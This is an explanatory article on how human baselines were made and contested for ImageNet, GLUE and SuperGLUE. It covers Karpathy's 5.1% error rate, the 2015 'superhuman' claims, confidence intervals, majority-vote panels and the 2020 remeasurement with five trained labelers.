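# Disputed superhuman claims on ImageNet, GLUE and SuperGLUE, and what they imply for claims that models exceed human moral raters

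## What a human baseline is and how one is made

A human baseline is the score that researchers report for people on a test, for comparison with an AI system's score. Between 2015 and 2021, developers announced systems that had passed the human baseline on ImageNet, a test that uses photographs, and on GLUE and SuperGLUE, which use English text. Critics disputed what those announcements meant, largely because of how the human scores were produced. More recent papers claim that language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, exceed people at rating moral content, and those claims also depend on human baselines.

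### What the three tests ask

ImageNet tests whether a system can name the object in a photograph by choosing from 1,000 categories that include velvet, water bottles and 120 breeds of dog. The famous scores come from a yearly contest built on ImageNet. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the contest, which used 100,000 test photographs from 2011 onward.

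GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation) has nine tasks on English sentences, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical, whether a film review is favourable, or whether one sentence follows from another. *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) averages the nine task scores into a single number.

SuperGLUE is the harder successor to GLUE. Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (*SuperGLUE*, 2019) picked its eight tasks to be beyond the systems of the day but solvable by most college-educated English speakers. In one item, the test-taker reads that a body cast a shadow over the grass and must choose whether this happened because the sun was rising or because the grass was cut.

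### The answer key

ImageNet, GLUE and SuperGLUE are benchmarks, meaning fixed sets of questions with an answer key. The answer counted as correct for each question is called its reference label. The system answers every question, a program compares its answers with the reference labels, and in the simplest case the score is the share that match. For some GLUE tasks the organisers keep the test labels private, so developers upload their system's answers to a website to get a score.

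A reference label is usually a record of what some people said about an item. To build ImageNet, researchers searched the web for each category's name and showed the resulting pictures to crowdworkers, who do short paid tasks online. The crowdworkers read a definition of the category and marked the pictures that contained it, and a picture went into the dataset only if a convincing majority said yes. Subtle categories needed more voters. Five might be necessary for a Burmese cat, and far fewer for a cat. In GLUE, the grammar labels come from linguistics books and journal articles, while crowdworkers labelled the largest of the tasks about whether one sentence follows from another. One SuperGLUE task uses only texts on which the people who originally labelled them agreed more than 80% of the time. This excludes the items people disagree about most, so it probably raises any human score on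 the task.

The labelling method limits what a score can mean. ImageNet has one reference label per photograph, but many photographs show several things. Russakovsky and colleagues describe a picture that contains a strawberry and an apple but is labelled only "strawberry". Someone who answers "apple" has correctly identified an object in the picture, but the answer doesn't match the label. To reduce this problem, the contest allowed five guesses per photograph and counted the answer as correct if any of them matched the label.

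Some benchmark labels are wrong. When the ImageNet team checked 1,500 test photographs by hand, they found only five bad labels. The text benchmarks seem less reliable. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) includes a SuperGLUE item whose passage describes shower gel as a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo. The question is whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel, and the reference label is "true". A careful reader would be marked wrong, but a system may still match the label because it can pick up accidental patterns linking the training items to the test items, which people cannot do.

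### The choices behind a human score

Researchers make a human baseline by having people answer the test items and scoring their answers against the reference labels, as they would score a system's. The score depends on several decisions that readers cannot work out from the score alone.

A human baseline depends heavily on who takes the test. For the GLUE baseline, Nangia and Bowman (2019), in *Human vs. Muppet*, hired crowdworkers. They scored 66.4 on the grammar task, where 100 means perfect agreement with the answer key. An earlier group of linguistics PhD students had scored 71.3, and either figure could have been reported as human performance on that task. The two groups saw different numbers of sentences, so the comparison is rough, but Nangia and Bowman attribute the gap to expertise.

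People also need practice, even at things they can already do. Anyone can recognise a dog, but a newcomer to ImageNet can miss the right answer because they don't know that the list of 1,000 categories includes it. The GLUE crowdworkers had 20 practice examples for each task. The systems they were compared with had been fine-tuned, meaning that a general model was trained further on labelled examples of one task. The largest GLUE task had 393,000 such examples.

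Researchers give people only a sample of the test items because people work slowly. The trained ImageNet annotators labeled about one photograph a minute, and at that rate the full test would take one person nearly 1,700 hours. The GLUE crowdworkers answered at most 500 items per task.

When several people answer the same item, researchers have to decide how to turn their answers into one score. They can score each person separately and average the results, take a majority vote and score the answer most annotators gave, or, where the answers are numbers, take the mean rating. The method can vary even between versions of the same benchmark. According to Declerck and colleagues, the reading-comprehension benchmark SQuAD 1.1 treated one worker's answer as the human prediction and the other workers' answers as the answer key. Its successor, SQuAD 2.0, used a majority vote.

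The SQuAD 1.1 arrangement also shows why it matters who wrote the answer key. When the test-takers and the key come from the same pool of workers, the human score measures how much those workers agree with each other. If another group, such as linguists, wrote the key, the score measures how well the test-takers reproduce that group's judgments. Either measure can differ from how often people are right.

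Benchmark builders have often left these details out. Declerck and colleagues want them to publish the number of annotators, their backgrounds and pay, the training and guidelines they received, how their answers were combined, and the individual answers, so that others can recompute the score. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models in chemistry and biology, has a similar list and adds how long people had and any differences between the human test and the AI's.

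### One rater or a panel

How researchers combine answers is the easiest of these choices to overlook, and it can change the score a lot. An individual baseline is one person's score, or the average of several people's separate scores. An aggregate baseline is the score of a panel's combined answer, such as a majority vote or a mean rating.

Take five raters who answer yes-or-no questions. Each is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent, so that one rater's mistake on an item makes a mistake by the others no more likely. The individual baseline is 80%. The majority is right whenever three, four or all five of them are right, and the probability of that is

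$$\binom{5}{3}(0.8)^3(0.2)^2+\binom{5}{4}(0.8)^4(0.2)+(0.8)^5 = 0.2048+0.4096+0.3277=0.942$$

The aggregate baseline is therefore 94.2%, even though no individual rater has become more accurate. A model that scores 88% beats each of the five raters by eight points but falls about six points short of their majority vote, so whether it outperforms humans depends on the choice of baseline.

The Marquis de Condorcet proved in 1785 that if each voter is independently right more than half the time, adding voters pushes the majority towards certainty. The reverse also holds, so on questions that mislead most people, a panel does worse than one of its members. If each of the five raters were right only 40% of the time, their majority would be right about 32% of the time. Such results also depend on the existence of an objectively correct alternative, which Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury Theorems*,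 call the main metaphysical assumption behind them and which is easy to grant for a photograph of a strawberry.

Independence is the assumption most likely to fail in practice. Raters share a language, a set of instructions and often a background, so they tend to get the same items wrong. Suppose that all five raters miss the same 12 items in every hundred, and that each gets 80 of the other 88 right, with independent errors. Each rater still scores 80%, but a vote can't correct an item that everyone gets wrong, so the panel can't score above 88%. The full calculation gives it 87.4%, and the model at 88% now scores slightly higher. If the raters made all their errors on the same items, the panel would score 80%, the same as a single rater.

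How much real panels gain therefore has to be measured, and it differs from test to test. Russakovsky and colleagues compared two trained people on ImageNet and found little sign that the two made the same mistakes. They suggested that a group might do better than either person alone, though two people are a small sample.

### Sampling error

A score on a sample of items is an estimate. Had the researchers drawn different items, the same people would have scored a little higher or lower. The usual way to express this is a 95% confidence interval, a range computed by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated samples. For a proportion $\hat p$ measured on $n$ items, the standard formula, as Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) give it in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, is

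$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

If a panel answered 90 of 100 items correctly, the standard error would be 0.03 and the 95% confidence interval would run from 84.1% to 95.9%. With 900 of 1,000 correct, the interval would run from 88.1% to 91.9%, which is about a third as wide with ten times as many items.

If a model scores 93% on the full test of 3,000 items, it leads the panel by three points. To get the interval for that lead, one adds the quantities under the panel's and the model's root signs before taking the square root. The interval is plus or minus six points, so the true difference could be zero or could favour the people. The model's 3,000 items barely narrow the interval, because nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the 100 items that the people answered. Giving the people and the model the same items usually narrows it, since a hard item then tends to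 lower both scores.

The formula is less reliable on small tests. If people get every item right, it gives an interval of zero width, implying certainty. Bowyer and colleagues found that with 100 items, its nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval, which is more reliable with few items or extreme scores. For a perfect 100 out of 100, the Wilson interval runs from 96.3% to 100%. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) reports that with 15 items, a conventional interval contained the true value 72% of the time and the Wilson interval 96%.

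These intervals describe only how much the score might change with different items, not with different raters. If the baseline is one person, testing them on a thousand more items would measure their accuracy very precisely but wouldn't show how accurate another person would be.

### Three meanings of "superhuman"

Writers use "superhuman" for at least three results. The weakest is scoring higher than a typical person. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) uses the word for models that pass average human accuracy on a benchmark. The second is outperforming the best person. That was the standard in chess, where IBM's Deep Blue played the world champion Garry Kasparov. Declerck and colleagues contrast this standard with the vague "human baseline" of language benchmarks. The third is scoring higher than a panel's combined answer.

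The same model can exceed one human baseline and fall short of another. If five raters with independent errors score 70%, 76%, 80%, 84% and 90%, their average is 80% and their majority vote is right 94.5% of the time. A model that scores 88% is superhuman only when compared with the average. A model that scores 92% also beats the best rater, but is still less accurate than the majority vote.

A single expert can be a harder standard than a panel, though. Consider a panel of one expert who is right 98% of the time and four people who are each right 60% of the time. Even with independent errors, the majority is right only 81% of the time, because the four can outvote the expert. A model that is right 88% of the time would beat this panel by seven points but still be ten points less accurate than the expert.

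## ImageNet, 2014 to 2015: one trained person and a 5.1% error rate

The human error rate that AI systems beat on ImageNet, 5.1%, came from one person who spent about a week in 2014 labelling photographs from the contest's test. In February 2015, five months after the figure appeared, Microsoft and Google each reported a system with a lower error rate and described the result as better than human. All of these are top-5 error rates, the share of photographs for which none of five guesses matches the reference label.

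### Finding a person to take the test

GoogLeNet, a neural network built at Google, won the 2014 contest with an error rate of 6.7% on the full test. The 2013 winner's error rate was 11.7%. Andrej Karpathy, a doctoral student in the Stanford lab that ran the contest, thought people would need a human score to make sense of the new figure.

*What I learned from competing against a ConvNet on ImageNet* (Karpathy, 2014) explains that people make errors on the test, even though people made the labels, because the test is harder than the labeling was. (A ConvNet, or convolutional network, is the type of neural network that had won the contest since 2012.) The crowdworkers who built the dataset answered a yes-or-no question about each picture, such as whether it showed a Border terrier, while someone taking the test sees only the photograph and has to find "Border terrier" in a list of 1,000 categories.

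Karpathy built a web page that showed the photograph on one side and the 1,000 categories on the other. Related categories were next to each other, so all the motor vehicles formed one block. Each category came with 13 example pictures from the training set. The user scrolled through the list or searched it by text, then clicked on five categories.

The lab considered hiring crowdworkers, and then paying undergraduates, but even colleagues who had worked on the contest found the task extremely hard. Karpathy then held a labelling party for the lab's experts. A later, easier version of the labelling page used GoogLeNet's predictions to cut the list to about 100 categories. People still overlooked categories and had error rates as high as 13 to 15%.

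Karpathy concluded that the most efficient way to get close to GoogLeNet's accuracy was to do the training and labelling himself. He practised on 500 photographs and then labelled 1,500 from the test, which took about 25 hours at roughly one a minute. Many needed only a glance, but identifying a dog breed or monkey species could take several minutes. He said he enjoyed only the first 200 or so. Russakovsky and colleagues' paper on the contest includes the results and refers to him only as annotator A1, but its figures match those in his post. A second expert from the lab, annotator A2, practised on 100 photographs and labelled 258.

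The 5.1% error rate came from the most persistent member of a specialist lab. Colleagues who put in less time made two to three times as many errors, so the figure is a poor guide to how a typical person would do. Russakovsky and colleagues also expected annotators with expert knowledge of animal species to do considerably better, so it isn't the limit of human performance either.

### The scores

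The two annotators had 204 photographs in common, which allows a direct comparison between them.

| | A1's photographs | A2's photographs | Photographs both labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 1,500 | 258 | 204 |
| A1's error | 5.1% | – | 5.4% |
| A2's error | – | 12.0% | 11.8% |
| GoogLeNet's error | 6.8% | 5.8% | 4.9% |
| Both people wrong | – | – | 2.4% |

On the 1,500 photographs, A1 made 76 errors and GoogLeNet made 102. Russakovsky and colleagues tested the difference for statistical significance and got a one-sided p-value of 0.022. If the two were equally accurate, chance would give A1 a lead at least this large about 2% of the time.

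That test treats the two scores as if they came from different photographs, but A1 and GoogLeNet labelled the same ones. A sharper comparison uses only the photographs that one of them got right and the other got wrong. A1 alone was right on 72 and GoogLeNet alone on 46. If they were equally accurate, those 118 should split about evenly, and a split this favourable to A1 would happen only about 1% of the time. This is fairly good evidence that A1 was better than the best system of 2014. On the 204 shared photographs, however, GoogLeNet made 10 errors and A1 made 11, which shows how much a small sample can differ from a larger one.

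Almost half of A2's errors came from not considering the right category. Russakovsky and colleagues conclude that a person needs a lot of practice to compete on this test. That is plausible, but with only one person at each level of training, the experiment can't separate the effect of 400 extra practice photographs from the effect of other differences between Karpathy (A1) and A2.

The 2.4% in the table is an estimate of what two people might achieve together. A photograph counts as correct if either annotator got it right, which was the case for all but 5 of the 204. Russakovsky and colleagues call this an "optimistic" human classifier. It is optimistic because the pair gets up to ten guesses, while GoogLeNet had five. A real pair would have to agree on five and would sometimes discard the right one. By the same method, A1 and GoogLeNet together would have an error rate of 2.0%, because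 both were wrong on only 30 of the 1,500 photographs.

These five shared errors are the basis for the suggestion by Russakovsky and colleagues that a group might do better still. Five is a small number, but it is more than independence would produce. If A1's 11 errors and A2's 24 had fallen on the photographs independently, the expected overlap would be

$$\frac{11 \times 24}{204} \approx 1.3$$

Two of the five photographs had wrong labels, so almost anyone would have gotten them wrong. Excluding them leaves an overlap of three, compared with about one expected if the errors were independent. The counts are too small to be conclusive, but they suggest that a panel on ImageNet would gain less accuracy than the standard calculation for independent voters predicts.

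### Different kinds of mistakes

Russakovsky and colleagues went through the errors on A1's sample by hand and assigned most of them to a cause.

| Cause | A1 (76 errors) | GoogLeNet (102 errors) |
|---|---|---|
| Telling similar species apart | 28 | 7 |
| Not knowing the category was on the list | 18 | – |
| Several objects in one photograph | 12 | 24 |
| Too few example pictures | 4 | – |
| Small or thin object | 0 | 22 |
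| Filter that changes colour or contrast | 0 | 13 |
| Painting, toy, statue or other abstract form | 0 | 6 |

Confusing similar species accounts for 37% of A1's errors, and being unaware of a category accounts for 24%. Nearly all of these errors came from missing knowledge. A1 could see the dog clearly but couldn't name the breed, or didn't remember that the list had a category for the object. The example pictures were also sometimes misleading. If all 13 pictures of a Kelpie, an Australian sheepdog, show a black coat, a person may wrongly conclude that a brown dog isn't a Kelpie.

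Many of GoogLeNet's errors were of a kind A1 never made. The network had trouble with sunglasses on a standing person, an ant on a stem, and the shadow of a child on a swing. A person can identify a mostly hidden quill from a few feathers near somebody's hand, because the hand makes a quill likely. Photographs with several objects were hard for both, because there was little to indicate which object was labeled and five guesses often weren't enough. This problem caused 16% of A1's errors and 24% of GoogLeNet's.

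The human score depended on preparation. Without the 18 errors that came from not knowing the list of classes, A1 would have made 58 errors, a rate of 3.9%. Without the 28 species errors as well, the rate would have been 2.0%. Practice could remove most of the list errors, and specialists in dogs and birds could remove many of the species errors.

Given this breakdown, a system could beat A1 by getting better at dog breeds and no better at quills, sunglasses or shadows. That would still be an achievement, since the test includes telling 120 breeds apart and few people can do that. But it would be weak evidence that the system was better than a person at recognising objects in everyday scenes.

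Russakovsky and colleagues predicted that people would soon need significant effort, expertise and time to outperform the best systems, but A1 had already needed all three.

### The claims of February 2015

Microsoft's result came first. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers: Surpassing Human-Level Performance on ImageNet Classification* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) reported an error rate of 4.94% on all 100,000 test photographs. The contest's server computed the figure, because the organisers keep the test labels private. Eckel (2015) announced the result on the company's research blog on 10 February, in *Microsoft Researchers’ Algorithm Sets ImageNet Challenge Milestone*.

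The paper made two technical changes. In most image networks of the time, each unit passed on a positive input unchanged and turned a negative one into zero. The Microsoft team's units instead computed

$$f(y) = \begin{cases} y & \text{if } y > 0 \\ ay & \text{if } y \le 0 \end{cases}$$

where the network learned the coefficient $a$ during training. On one of their large models this cut the error from 6.51% to 6.28%. The team also worked out how large the initial random weights should be, so that signals neither faded away nor blew up as they passed through many layers.

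Google followed on 11 February with an error rate of 4.8%. Its researchers had developed batch normalisation, a method that rescales the signals between a network's layers during training so that it learns in far fewer steps. They described their result as exceeding the accuracy of human raters. The plural is misleading, because only one rater had reached 5.1% and the other rater measured had an error rate of 12.0%. Karpathy, of the Stanford lab, also uses the plural on the public version of the labelling page, where he gives 5.1% as the error rate of "our best annotators".

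The Microsoft paper is more careful in its text than in its subtitle. Kaiming He and colleagues explain that the 5.1% error rate comes from one well-trained annotator, who labelled a random subset of 1,500 images and had example pictures to consult. They also warn that a better score on this dataset doesn't show that machines are better than people at recognising objects in general. On everyday categories, such as those in the older Pascal VOC benchmark, machines still made obvious errors in cases that are trivial for people.

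In their own results, the system made no errors in 113 of the 1,000 categories, but it failed on 49% of the letter openers, 38% of the spotlights and 36% of the restaurants. Recognizing a spotlight often requires understanding the scene. For one spotlight photograph, the system's five guesses were acoustic guitar, stage, microphone, electric guitar and banjo. The system did best on the kinds of fine distinctions that had given A1 the most trouble. For example, it did well with a coucal, a komondor and a yellow lady's slipper, which most people could identify only as a bird, a dog and a flower.

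Another difference, which He and colleagues didn't discuss, is that A1 was one person, while the 4.94% came from combining the outputs of six networks. Their best single network had an error rate of 5.71%, which is higher than A1's 5.1%. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the 5.71% was measured on the validation photographs, which developers use to check their systems before the final test. The six networks combined also had a higher error rate than the 2.4% estimated for two people together, although that estimate is generous. The Microsoft system therefore did better only when combined networks were compared with one person.

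This doesn't make the result illegitimate, because six networks can run as one program, and a company that wants photographs labelled has no reason to care how many networks the program contains. But the company could also hire several people, and the 5.1% error rate comes from only one.

### A margin of two or three photographs

Microsoft's winning margin was 0.16 percentage points, equivalent to 2.4 photographs out of 1,500. If A1 had labeled two more photographs correctly, his 74 errors would have given him an error rate of 4.93%, just below Microsoft's.

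The 95% confidence interval for A1's score, by the usual formula for a proportion, is plus or minus 1.1 points, or 4.0% to 6.2%. The interval for Microsoft's score is about plus or minus 0.13 points, because it was measured on 100,000 photographs. Almost all of the uncertainty in the comparison therefore comes from A1's score, whose margin of error is about seven times as large as Microsoft's lead. The significance test that gave a p-value of 0.022 for A1's lead over GoogLeNet gives about 0.4 for Microsoft's lead over A1. Microsoft's score and Google's 4.8% both fall within A1's interval.

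Other sources of error were roughly as large as Microsoft's lead. About five of the 1,500 photographs had wrong labels, twice the number that separated A1 from the Microsoft system. GoogLeNet's error rate was 6.80% on A1's photographs and 6.66% on the full test, which suggests that A1's sample may have been slightly harder than average. That 0.14-point difference is nearly as large as Microsoft's lead.

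The February papers showed that the best systems had matched A1, but their evidence didn't support "surpassed". In December 2015, *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015), from the same Microsoft team, described the networks that had won that year's contest with an error rate of 3.57%. This is below the bottom of A1's interval, so sampling error can't plausibly explain the lead. It was still a lead over one person, and having A1 label more photographs wouldn't have shown how other trained people compare.

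### The year depends on the person

Karpathy added a note to his post on 14 February 2015, after the Microsoft and Google results. He was astonished by the speed of progress but objected to treating his score as a constant: "Human accuracy is not a point. It lives on a tradeoff curve." People can become more accurate with more effort and expertise. His own error rate was 5.1%, while his labmates, who had almost no training and less patience, had error rates of up to 15%. From the kinds of errors he had made, he estimated that a group of very dedicated experts might get down to 3%, with about 2% as an optimistic limit. According to his website, people still jokingly call him "the reference human for ImageNet".

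If human accuracy is a curve, the year in which AI systems passed it depends on which point on the curve they are compared with. The contest's records can be used to work out how much that year varies. *Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC) 2017* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2017) gives the winning error rate for every year from 2010 to 2017, a period in which it fell from 28% to 2.25%.

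*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (AI Impacts, 2020) includes a small experiment on the low end of the human range. Five untrained people used Karpathy's labelling page, taking as long as their patience allowed. They were the researchers and a few of their friends, not a random sample. Their error rates ranged from 11% to 26%, with a median of 19%.

| Human standard | Error rate | First yearly winner below it |
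|---|---|---|
| Median of five untrained people | 19% | 2012 (16.4%) |
| A2, after 100 practice photographs | 12.0% | 2013 (11.7%) |
| A1, after 500 practice photographs | 5.1% | 2015 (3.57%) |
| Karpathy's estimate for a group of experts | 3% | 2016 (2.99%) |
| A1 and A2 combined | 2.4% | 2017 (2.25%) |
| Karpathy's optimistic limit | 2% | None by 2017 |

The date when AI surpassed humans on ImageNet depends on which of the Stanford lab's human standards is used. It is 2013 for A2, 2015 for A1 and 2017 for the two combined. A 2013 claim that AI had surpassed a trained expert would have been accurate about A2, but nobody could have made it then because there was no human score until 2014.

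The dates are rough because the winners' error rates come from the full test and the human ones from small samples of it. The date for A1 is the firmest of the three. A2's 95% interval runs from about 8% to 16%, and GoogLeNet in 2014 was the first winner clearly below it. The combined pair made 5 errors in 204 photographs, which gives a Wilson interval of 1.1% to 5.6%, and the winners of 2015, 2016 and 2017 all fall inside it. Those photographs may also have been easier than average, since GoogLeNet's error on them was 4.9% instead of its usual 6.7%. Scaling up the pair's error rate in the same proportion gives about 3.3%, which the 2016 winner beat.

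The group figures at the bottom of the table are the least tested. A1 and A2 never worked together on a photograph, and Karpathy projected his 3% and 2% from one person's mistakes. *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* later tested five trained labelers and counted any valid label for a photograph as correct.

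## ImageNet measured again with five trained people, 2018 onwards

In a year-long experiment, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, and Google Brain remeasured human accuracy on ImageNet with five people and a different scoring method. All five did better than the AI systems of early 2015, which Microsoft and Google had described as better than human. The best of the five also beat the best model of 2020, though newer models had passed that person by 2022.

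### ImageNetV2

Developers had spent years tuning their systems on the same 50,000 validation photographs, and the project began with a concern that these systems might do worse on other photographs. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* by building the test a second time. They took new photographs from Flickr, uploaded in about the same period as the originals, and gave crowdworkers the original task and instructions. The new test, ImageNetV2, has 10,000 photographs in the same 1,000 categories.

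Every model did worse on the new test set. Top-1 accuracy, the share of photographs for which a model's single guess matches the reference label, fell by 11 to 14 points. The best model's score fell from 83% to 72%. That model's top-5 accuracy fell from 96% to 90%, a loss equal to about five years of progress.

Chance can't explain this, because the sampling error on 10,000 photographs is at most about one point. Tuning is also an unlikely cause. It should have hurt the newest models most, since they came at the end of the longest series of adjustments, but Recht and colleagues found the opposite. Across all the models, the two scores followed a straight line:

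$$\text{acc}_{\text{new}} = 1.11 \cdot \text{acc}_{\text{orig}} - 20.2\%$$

Each point a model gained on the old test corresponded to 1.1 points on the new one, and the models' ranking hardly changed. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were slightly harder and that models are very sensitive to small differences in how people select the pictures. They added that this brittleness puts claims of human-level performance into context.

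A statistical error accounts for much of the difference in difficulty. To make the two tests comparable, Recht and colleagues had matched photographs by selection frequency, the share of crowdworkers who agreed that a picture showed its category. That share is noisy when only a few people vote, so some pictures were included because their measured share was too high by chance. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) measured the frequencies again and corrected for the bias, which left 3.6 points of the average 11.7-point drop in accuracy unexplained.

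### Scoring one guess against several right answers

If the new photographs were harder, they might be harder for people too. Vaishaal Shankar, Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues tested this in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (2020) after changing the scoring.

Top-1 accuracy is too strict for photographs that show several categories, because it accepts only the single reference label, which may even name something in the background. Top-5 accuracy, the measure behind the 2015 claims, is too lenient. ImageNet has five categories of turtle, so a system that can't tell turtles apart can guess all five and be marked right on every turtle photograph. Shankar and colleagues therefore used multi-label accuracy, the share of photographs for which a single guess is among the labels judged correct.

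The new measurement required a new answer key for 40,683 photographs, about half from the original validation set and half from ImageNetV2. Over three months, three of the five labelers, known as A, B and C, judged whether the first guesses of 72 models were correct, making 182,597 separate judgments. They accepted an extra label if the photograph showed a second object, if one category included another (an African elephant with tusks is also a "tusker"), or if the picture didn't show which label was right, as with a shore that could belong to a lake or a sea. In this first round, 18.2% of the validation photographs got more than one label.

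The median model's multi-label accuracy was 8.9 points higher than its top-1 accuracy and 7.4 points lower than its top-5 accuracy. The models' ranking changed little, so the older measures were adequate for comparing models with each other, but much less suitable for comparing models with people.

### Training the five labelers

The new training addressed the causes of human error found in 2014: similar species, forgotten categories and too few example pictures. From October 2019 the five labelers practised for about two months on 3,000 photographs that were not in the test. They set themselves exercises on dogs, insects, monkeys, rays, and marmots and beavers, with immediate feedback. They also wrote a 400-page guide to telling similar categories apart, which covered 431 of them, and consulted a dog-show judge with 20 years of experience. While labelling, they could search the category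 list or browse it as a tree, and they had 100 example pictures per category, up from 13 in 2014.

The test consisted of 1,000 photographs from the original validation set and 1,000 from ImageNetV2, shuffled together. Each person labelled all 2,000 over 28 days, using only the guide and the example pictures for help. The median time per photograph was 26 seconds, but a few took as long as 40 minutes. The median total was 36 hours, or an average of 65 seconds per photograph.

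### The results

The table gives multi-label accuracy in percent. FixRes, the best of the 72 models, was trained on a billion Instagram photographs. ResNet-50 is a widely used network with the same type of design as the 2015 contest winner.

| | ImageNet, all | ImageNetV2, all | ImageNet, objects | ImageNetV2, objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 84.2 | 75.7 | 82.5 | 72.8 |
| AdvProp | 93.6 | 88.3 | 92.3 | 86.7 |
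| FixRes | 95.5 | 89.6 | 95.0 | 89.1 |
| Labeler A | 91.9 | 91.1 | 97.0 | 96.7 |
| Labeler B | 94.7 | 93.9 | 98.3 | 97.8 |
| Labeler C | 96.2 | 96.7 | 99.1 | 99.8 |
| Labeler D | 95.7 | 94.8 | 98.8 | 98.4 |
| Labeler E | 97.3 | 96.5 | 98.8 | 97.0 |

On the original photographs, Labeler E beat FixRes by 1.8 points. Shankar and colleagues used McNemar's test, which considers only the photographs that only one of the two got right, and found a p-value of 0.037. That is modest evidence, and it compares the best of five people with the best of 72 models, both chosen after the scores were known. The five people averaged 95.2%, slightly below FixRes, and Labeler A, at 91.9%, was behind both FixRes and AdvProp. In 2020 one could fairly say that the best models had matched trained people on these photographs, but not that they had outperformed every trained person.

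On ImageNetV2, all five people scored higher than every model. Even Labeler B, who came fourth, scored 93.9%, against 89.6% for FixRes (p = 0.0002). The human scores differed by less than one point between ImageNet and ImageNetV2, while the models scored 5 to 8 points lower on ImageNetV2.

Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, argue that much of the ImageNetV2 drop comes from accepting only one label per photograph. They count more than one valid label for 48% of ImageNetV2 photographs, compared with 16% of the originals, so a model has more chances to name a real object and be marked wrong. When they accepted any valid label, the drop shrank to less than one point for 78 of 315 models, but it was still as large as 11 points for others. The 48% and 16% come from two annotation projects with different procedures,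 however. The paper also cites Shankar and colleagues, who found much closer rates of 34.4% and 30.0% in 1,000 photographs from each set. Since the models in the table still lost 5 points or more under multi-label scoring, the number of labels probably explains only part of the drop.

### Objects and dogs

As in 2014, people and models made different kinds of mistakes. On the 590 categories of inanimate objects, even the weakest labeler beat the best model, by 2 points on the original photographs and by more than 7 on ImageNetV2. The labelers lost most of their points on animals. Leaving out the 118 dog breeds raised their scores on the original photographs by an average of 1.9 points and raised FixRes's score by about half a point.

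All five people got the same 10 photographs wrong, nine of dogs and one of a monkey. The 27 photographs that all 72 models got wrong included 19 of objects, such as a cup, a nail and a spotlight. Only two photographs, both of dogs, were in both groups.

The 10 errors shared by all five people limit how much a majority vote could add, especially on dogs, as did the overlap between the two annotators of 2014. If the five had made their errors independently, the chance of all five missing a given photograph would have been about one in five million, and none of the 2,000 photographs would be expected to be missed by everyone.

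The labelers also seemed to know which photographs were hard for them. On the three quarters of photographs that typically took them a minute or less, they scored between 97.6% and 99.5% in the original set, and FixRes scored 96.2%.

### The 2015 claims reconsidered

Shankar and colleagues report that the five labelers performed 3 to 9 points better than the systems of early 2015. This implies that those systems would have had a multi-label accuracy of about 88 or 89%, below even Labeler A's. That figure is plausible because Microsoft's top-5 accuracy was about 95%, and subtracting the typical 7.4-point difference between the two measures gives just under 88%.

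The 2015 systems had not surpassed "human-level performance" if that means being better than trained people at naming what is in a photograph. They had matched one person, Karpathy, on a measure that allowed five guesses. That narrower result still stands, because nobody knows what he would have scored with a single guess. The five labelers were also better prepared than he was, with more practice photographs and nearly eight times as many example pictures, which must explain some of their lead over the 2015 systems.

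### Labelers who wrote the answer key

All five labelers co-wrote the study because, Shankar and colleagues explain, they couldn't expect outsiders to learn 1,000 categories and label thousands of photographs. They may have tried harder than hired labelers would have, which makes their results useful for learning what people can do but not very useful for learning how a typical person would perform. A more serious problem is that labelers A, B and C had already seen the test photographs when they made the reference labels.

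The study had two safeguards against participants remembering the photographs. A, B and C didn't look at the data for six months, and D and E had never seen the test photographs. If memory had helped, A, B and C should have done better than D and E, but they averaged 94.3% on the original photographs, while D and E averaged 96.5%. One of the two newcomers also had the best individual score, and the person with the worst had helped write the answer key. Memory is therefore unlikely to explain the human lead.

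The labelers still had a subtler advantage over the models, because the people who defined the guide's category boundaries also took the test and ruled on disputed answers. After the test, the labelers judged answers that only people had given, because the first answer key covered only models' guesses. To limit bias, they couldn't look up their own answers and judged randomly chosen model guesses at the same time. But where a category is vague, a labeler could score well by sharing the group's conventions, and no model had access to the guide. This matters little for objects such as a cup or a nail, so the study's results on objects are its most secure.

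Shankar and colleagues warn that their figures are not a ceiling on human accuracy and expect that people could do better with longer training. Labeler A scored 91.9% and Labeler E 97.3%, although they had much the same training.

### Which remaining errors are real

By 2020 the best models made so few mistakes that errors in ImageNet's own labels accounted for a large share of their measured errors. For *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020), Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues had crowdworkers check the original labels against alternatives proposed by a group of models. Five people judged each disputed photograph, answering yes, no or maybe for up to eight candidate labels at a time. Several recent models agreed with the resulting labels more often than the original ImageNet labels did.

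The same study found that models had learned which of several correct labels was likely to be the reference label. Photographs labelled "desktop computer", for example, usually also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk. A system that picked one of the correct labels at random would match the reference label about 30% of the time, but two leading models matched it 71% of the time. This raises a model's top-1 score without making it any better at recognising things, and a person who hasn't studied the reference labels can't raise their score this way.

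In *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022), Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues examined every remaining mistake of a large Google model, ViT-3B, on the 20,000 validation photographs that Shankar and colleagues had relabelled. A panel of five reviewed 676 apparent errors and dismissed 298 because the model's answer was right or defensible or the label was faulty. In one case, the model had called a yellow car a taxi. The panel identified the city from a bridge in the background and found that taxis there looked the same.

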